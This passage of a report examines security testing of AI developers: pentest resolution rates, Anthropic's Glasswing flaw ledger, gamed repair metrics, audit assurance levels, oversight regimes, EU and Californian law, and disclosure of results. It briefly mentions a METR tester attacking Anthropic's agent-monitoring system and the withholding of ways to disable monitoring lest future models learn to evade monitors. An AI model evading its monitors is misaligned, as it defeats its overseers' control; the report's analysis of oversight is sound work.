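The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), the largest published analysis, covers more than 16,500 penetration tests that the testing company Cobalt carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Organisations resolved 52 per cent of all findings. The typical organisation resolved 86 per cent of its high-risk findings, so many of the unresolved findings were probably less serious.

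| Measure | All tests | Tests of AI and language-model applications |
|---|---|---|
| Findings rated high-risk | 12% | 32% |
| High-risk findings resolved | 86% at the typical organisation | 38% (21% a year earlier) |

The two resolution figures aren't exactly comparable, because one describes a typical organisation and the other a type of test. But tests of AI applications had the lowest resolution rate of any type. These applications include products such as customer-service chatbots, so the figures don't show how quickly a leading developer would fix flaws in the system that stores its model weights.

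Organisations also take longer to fix findings than they plan. The median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings, while many aim for seven, according to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026). The fastest organisations resolve half of their high-risk findings within ten days, and the slowest tenth take 249 days.

The CBEST results suggest that some weaknesses keep coming back. In 13 exercises in 2025, testers exploited unpatched systems, passwords stored in plain text, and service accounts with too few restrictions, like the one in the dashboard example. They also found poor separation between development and live systems, and monitoring that failed to detect data leaving the network. The previous year's report had found "continued gaps" in basic defences (Financial Institutions News, *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024*, 2024).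 The American exercise of 2024 also found too little protection at the network level. Different firms may take part each year, so these reports show that the weaknesses are common in the industry, but not that individual firms failed to fix them.

### Anthropic's ledger of 2026

Project Glasswing is an Anthropic programme that uses the company's AI models to find flaws in important software. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 possible flaws in open-source projects, according to a dashboard published by Anthropic (2026). A linked ledger tracks individual findings. How many have been fixed depends on which figures a reader compares:

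| Fixed flaws | Compared with | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 37,966 possible flaws | 0.6% |
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 5,083 that the ledger lists as fixed or reported | 4% |
| 629 patched, according to the dashboard | 5,087 reported to the software's maintainers | 12% |

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, uses the count of 217 in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that the dashboard counts 629 patched flaws. The 12 per cent figure is the fairest measure of how maintainers responded, because they couldn't repair flaws that nobody had reported to them. The 0.6 per cent figure also reflects the time Anthropic and its partners need to check findings before reporting them.

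The trend also depends on the source. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger between 8 September and 2 November. The dashboard's count rose by 208 patches in about the same period, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) reports for early September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. In May, the dashboard listed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 per cent, as quoted by Openwall (2026). The share repaired has roughly doubled since then, but most reported flaws remain open.

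Checking the findings takes much of the time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by October. By then Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, leaving the maintainers to do the checking. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. The models also overstate severity. Among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent.

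Checking findings carefully before reporting them may help get more of them fixed. Cornelißen's own project reproduces every finding first, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it has reported. That project is tiny by comparison and chooses which software to examine, so checking may not be the only reason for its higher fix rate.

An AI developer that tests its own systems doesn't have to wait for volunteers to repair them. Companies that used Anthropic's models on their own products released patches quickly. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

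### Whether testing prevents breaches

Repairing more flaws doesn't necessarily prevent more breaches. VulnCheck linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, and patches may have prevented others, but most of the 442 repairs probably stopped no attack. Because an attacker needs only one good path, repairing the two flaws that attackers exploit can improve security more than repairing the other 440.

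Studies that compare organisations can be misleading too. Cobalt customers that test continuously are 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as those that test only occasionally or for compliance. But the continuous testers may also have more money and better staff, which would make them faster whatever their testing schedule. A study of breaches could instead make testing look less effective than it is, because a company that has just been breached has a strong reason to start testing.

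A randomised trial would avoid these problems but would need far too many companies. Suppose 5 per cent of companies suffer a serious breach each year and testing halves that rate. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in one year, researchers would need about 900 companies with testing and 900 without. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and they might not notice or disclose every theft.

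A single developer could run a smaller trial on its own systems. It could choose half of its computing clusters at random, test and repair those, and then have a new team attack every cluster six months later. If the new team found fewer paths to the weights in the clusters tested earlier, the testing probably caused the improvement. The trial would not measure breaches, but testing is supposed to prevent them by removing such paths. The developer should still repair any urgent flaw it knows about in the untested half.

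Tests can also create new risks. In the 2024 American exercise, the red team got in through a backdoor that another company had left after an earlier security test.

Critics often object that fixing findings one at a time leaves their causes in place. The Bank of England agrees that "tactical fixes alone are insufficient", and blames recurring flaws on underlying problems such as poor records of equipment and weak control of accounts. In the dashboard example, a developer that fixed only the reported account would have left 11 other accounts able to read the weights, and the next test might have found one of them.

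The developer should contain each flaw at once with a quick repair and track the root cause as a separate task with its own owner and deadline. Redesigning a company's permissions can take a year, and without the quick repair the path to the weights would stay open in the meantime. The developer can close the root-cause task only when a tester looks for the same kind of flaw elsewhere and fails to find it.

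### Measures and how people game them

Managers need a few numbers to tell whether repairs are working. But once bonuses or reputations depend on a number, staff have a reason to improve the number instead of the security.

| Measure | What it can show | How someone can game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | How long attackers have to use a known flaw | Start the clock late, or leave out findings that are still open | Count from the tester's report and include open findings |
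| Reopened findings | Whether repairs last | Skip retests, or record a returning flaw as a new one | Publish the share retested and let the testers decide what counts as the same flaw |
| Attack paths removed | Whether the weights are harder to reach | Count small variations of one path as separate paths | Also report how many paths remain and how long the easiest takes |
| Overdue findings | Whether owners meet their deadlines | Accept the risk or lower the severity just before the deadline | Report acceptances and changes in severity next to the overdue count |

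An average time to fix that leaves out open findings can make a slow team look fast. If a team repairs five findings in three days each and never repairs another five, its average is three days. The share of findings still open after 30 days is much more informative, and in this case it is 50 per cent.

Honest changes in counting can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of its totals, including flaws reported to maintainers, fell in November because the company stopped counting many duplicates. Removing duplicates makes the count more accurate, but it also raises the share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched, even if no more flaws have been patched. To compare two dates fairly, the developer has to recalculate the older figure under the new rule.

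Reported repair figures depend partly on who reports them. In Cyentia's survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 57 per cent of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15 per cent of practitioners agreed. A board that wants to know whether the weights are safer should therefore hear directly from the people who make the repairs and those who retest them.

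## Who tests AI developers and what the results show

Unlike an AI developer's board, customers, governments and the public usually can't question the people who repair and retest its systems. What they know about the developer's security therefore depends on who tests it and how much the testers are allowed to disclose.

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
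| Internal team | Potentially everything, all year | Knows the systems, but may share the builders' assumptions | Low | Managers, sometimes the board |
| Hired firm | What the contract allows, often for a few weeks | Broad experience of attacks, less of training clusters | Limited, because the client pays and sets the scope | The client |
| Independent auditor | What the developer agrees to show | Varies, because the field is new | Higher, if the developer can't choose a lenient one | The client, and perhaps the public in summary |
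| Government testers | Set by agreement or by law | May know secret methods of foreign states | High towards the developer, but governments have interests of their own | The government and the developer |

Developers are hiring people with rare skills for their internal teams. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA, according to Constantin. But internal testers may report to the managers who approved the controls being tested, and may share the builders' assumption that anything inside the network can be trusted.

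A hired firm is less likely to share that assumption, but the client decides what the firm may attack. A developer could hire a good firm, exclude the training cluster from the test, and then truthfully announce that outside experts had failed to reach the weights.

Government testers may know attack methods that no private firm has seen. However, an intelligence agency that learns of an unpublished flaw may prefer to use it rather than have it fixed. Most government tests of AI have also examined what models can do, which doesn't show how hard the models would be to steal. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the UK's AISI assessed 30 models in this way between 2023 and 2025.

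Some evidence suggests that outsiders find problems that a developer's own staff miss. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the company's August 2026 report that AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Anthropic also aims to be better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. Breaking into a network takes different skills, so the comparison may not apply to penetration testing.

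### How sure an auditor can be

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check developers' claims about safety and security, using information the public can't see. The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use. This matters for security because a developer's most valuable weights may belong to a model it hasn't released.

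Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the developer, mainly about a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less trust in the developer's statements, and a view of the whole company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
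| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet |

To check a two-party approval rule, an AAL-1 auditor might read the policy and the records the developer chose to provide. An AAL-2 auditor might choose the records, interview staff and watch someone try to get around the rule. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to confirm that there is no hidden copy of the weights that the rule doesn't cover.

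Assurance levels are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels, which describe the attackers that a developer can withstand. An assurance level describes the evidence for such a claim. A developer could have SL4 protection with only AAL-1 evidence, or a thorough AAL-2 audit could show that its protection reaches only SL2. Anyone who quotes a security level should therefore also explain how the assessor reached it.

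Penetration testing suggests that secrecy doesn't have to prevent deep access in such audits, but that a client who chooses the tester, the scope and the payment can weaken the result. To limit this influence, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and make people wait before moving between developers and auditors. They would also use standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Auditors would set their own criteria instead of only checking measures the company had selected, and a non-profit body could take away a poor auditor's accreditation.

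Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI developers and could gain from more auditing. The proposal also depends on auditors who mostly don't exist yet. If governments demanded AAL-2 audits before enough people could do them well, the audits might become the checkbox exercises the paper warns against.

### The risk that testers bring

Giving outsiders access creates new ways to attack a developer. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and other consultations, involving 39 experts in all, to identify seven risks from outside evaluators:

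- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- theft of the evaluator's credentials
- access that continues after the evaluation.

Some of these have already happened, as when someone stole a key from the evaluator METR and when a security tester left a backdoor at an American infrastructure organisation. The incidents of summer 2026 also showed that a badly isolated test environment can endanger other companies.

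Hurel and colleagues use expert judgement rather than measured rates to rate the severity of each risk for six types of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. They then assign protective measures to the developer, the evaluator or both. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project.

Penetration testers can often avoid the worst of these risks by reading a marker file instead of the weights, working on the developer's own computers and using accounts that expire on the last day of the test. The developer should then try those accounts to confirm they no longer work. The risks are harder to avoid when evaluators study a model's internal workings, because some of them need access to the weights themselves.

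The RUSI study leaves out government regulators, which can also be attacked. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* carries a Reuters account of a *New York Times* report that suspected Chinese hackers had breached networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is right, a government office that keeps full descriptions of developers' weaknesses could become one of the best places to steal those descriptions.

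### Four ways to organise oversight

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), RAND researchers studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies, and outlined four ways to oversee AI developers.

| Model | Who takes part | How the overseer checks security | Expected security | Burden on industry |
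|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, audits and independent government penetration tests | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want government customers | Vulnerability scans and outside audits | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Volunteers | Vulnerability scans and outside audits | Medium-low | Low |
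| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers | No common check | Low | Low |

Only the first model requires developers to undergo government penetration tests. The second and third rely on scans and audits, which can miss an attack path made up of several minor faults. Either of these two could add a penetration test without becoming compulsory for the whole industry. Under the fourth model, Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to the government's existing testing programmes.

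A government test would be particularly useful if testers could use classified intelligence to make up for the lack of public accounts of weight theft. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, has called for them to get classified threat assessments and specialist help.

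Mitch and colleagues warn that strict compulsory standards could slow innovation, keep small firms out and harm American competitiveness. Some of the improvements Rosen recommends, such as isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can see, could also slow model development. The RAND researchers consider strict rules justified if advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if the risk is smaller. Their ratings compare possible designs, since nobody has tried the four models on AI developers and measured the results.

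### What European and American law requires

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Each signatory defines which attackers its security should withstand, including outsiders without state backing, as well as insiders. RAND's SL3 covers a similar group of attackers.

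The code calls for regular red-team exercises against signatories' networks and buildings, bug bounties where suitable, and independent security reviews where needed. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office information about their security and any outside reviews, and they must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. A signatory can replace a listed measure, including a test, with another that achieves the same objective.

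OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show that it complies in another way.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, order changes and restrict the model's sale in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act lets the Commission request access to a model through its interface or other technical means, including source code. The Act doesn't mention attacking a developer's network, so it is unclear whether the Commission could order a penetration test.

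California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing. These developers must publish how they protect unreleased model weights and how they use outsiders to assess serious risks and safeguards. The law doesn't require an independent audit or a penetration test.

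California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model that the thief simply kept for later use, although the European code asks signatories to report such a theft. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

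The EU has more demanding rules than any of these for important banks, which must undergo threat-led tests under a regulator's supervision. An AI developer that signs the European code mostly organises its own exercises and decides what the testers may attack.

### What is known about developers' security

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The Jerusalem Post attributes the rating to two unnamed people and says Reuters could not verify it. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic replied that RAND had conducted the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

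The reply is a reasonable objection to the method. A reviewer without internal access can study published policies, talk to former employees and look for exposed systems, but can't find out whether the bandwidth limit covers every route or whether staff would notice a theft. The rating is therefore much weaker evidence than a penetration test, and the true level could be higher or lower.

Anthropic's August risk report nevertheless suggests a similar level. According to ai.rud.is's summary, the company designed its protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of unknown flaws. SL3 covers insiders with real access, so excluding sophisticated insiders could by itself put Anthropic just below that level. That exclusion may apply to many people, possibly including some staff at cloud companies.

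Anthropic also wrote that no leading developer, including itself, could withstand the attackers it had excluded. By contrast, thezvi reports that its recommendations for the whole industry call for protection against theft even by malicious insiders with high-level access. Anthropic plans to fund "moonshot R&D for security" against the best-resourced attackers. The gap could still grow, because better defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive.

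Other developers have published policies that are hard to compare with these statements.

| Developer | What it has stated publicly | What the statement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its 2025 framework requires stronger security for models with dangerous capabilities | A RAND level |
| Google DeepMind | Its 2025 framework recommends protection in line with RAND levels, up to SL4 for the most serious capabilities | The level it has reached |
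| xAI | Its 2025 framework claims enough security to stop a motivated thief without state backing | The evidence for that claim |
| Meta | Its 2025 framework promises restricted access and protection against theft for high-risk models | Which attackers it could stop |
| Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | In 2024 a group of 17 companies promised to protect data and infrastructure | A common security level |

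None of these statements includes the result of a penetration test. Google DeepMind's statement is useful because it links each level of danger to a level of protection, which an auditor could check. The security xAI claims is close to SL3, but xAI gives outsiders no way to test the claim.

The developers of many Chinese models publish the weights, so theft of those weights isn't a concern. The developers still need to protect training data, customers' conversations and unreleased models. The open database that Wiz found at DeepSeek in January 2025 is stronger evidence about the company's security at the time than the promise it had signed a month earlier.

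One outside test at Anthropic has produced a published result. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. The exercise was small and didn't test whether an outsider could steal the model weights, but it did show that Anthropic's internal testing of the monitor had been incomplete.

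### Publishing the results or keeping them secret

Secrecy is most justified while a flaw remains unfixed, because a full test report contains working instructions for an attack, and details of a monitor's weaknesses help anyone who wants to avoid it. Anthropic's public risk report leaves out simple ways to disable the monitoring, partly to keep them out of the training data of future AI models, which could otherwise learn how to evade their own monitors.

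Publishing test results can also make testing worse. A manager who knows that the results will appear in the news may choose an easy scope or a friendly tester. Staff may argue about the wording of a finding instead of fixing the flaw.

However, secrecy prevents outsiders from judging risks that they share. If a state steals a model that can find software flaws, the victims may be hospitals or power companies that never did business with the developer. Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, argues that the companies could do much more and should be required to. Lawmakers can't decide whether she is right about particular controls without knowing how those controls perform.

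Questions from outsiders can also expose gaps in a company's own account. After Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents from its hacking tests, a letter from the office of US Representative Casar listed questions that the company had not fully answered. They included which models and dates the company's review covered and whether there were other incidents, as there turned out to be.

Developers can publish general ratings, which give an attacker little help, and withhold specific details. A foreign intelligence service probably learns nothing from reading that Anthropic can't stop it, but the name of an exempted account could save it months.

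### Summaries, attestations and redacted reports

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the board, senior executives and sometimes regulators, and publishing a shortened or redacted version. A shortened report is easy to read, but the company may leave out the worst findings. This would be less of a problem if the auditor wrote the shortened report and the company could only correct factual errors and remove dangerous details.

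In an attestation, the tester signs a short statement about what happened. For a red-team exercise, it might read:

Six testers spent 12 weeks trying to reach the weights of an unreleased model. They had the design documents and started with a contractor's account, but did not attack the backup site or try to bribe staff. In week nine they reached a marker file, and defenders did not notice. After the company changed its permissions, a second team could not repeat the attack.

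This invented statement includes enough detail to judge how demanding the test was, but leaves out server names and attack methods. A statement that "an independent firm tested our security" would be nearly useless by comparison. The developer can wait until after the retest to publish, as long as it sets a deadline so that an unrepaired flaw can't delay publication forever.

A redacted report provides more detail, but readers must trust whoever removed the text. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted passages to an internal review team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. This review gives readers some protection against a company that hides embarrassing facts by calling them dangerous. California's law offers a weaker safeguard. Developers may redact published documents to protect security or trade secrets, but must describe and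 justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

In August, Anthropic named ten controls that protect its model weights but redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Readers therefore can't tell whether a given control, such as two-party approval, has a serious exception. Anthropic could have published the severity of each caveat without describing the weakness.

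Reviewers who see confidential material can still criticise a company in public. Anthropic shared non-public information with METR for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The review covered the risks of automated research, not the protection of model weights, but a security auditor could work under similar terms. On the day of the *Financial Times* report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems.

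Regulators can also publish combined results without naming anyone, as the Bank of England does after its exercises with financial firms. This works less well for AI because the field has so few leading developers. If a report on four companies described a theft through a rented training cluster, readers could probably guess which company it was.

All these methods can mislead if developers publish only the tests they pass. Suppose testers have an even chance of reaching the weights in each exercise. If a developer runs four independent exercises, there is a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.5^4) that the testers fail in at least one, and the developer could publish only that result. To prevent this, the developer can register each exercise with an auditor or regulator before it starts, and publish the outcome of every exercise.
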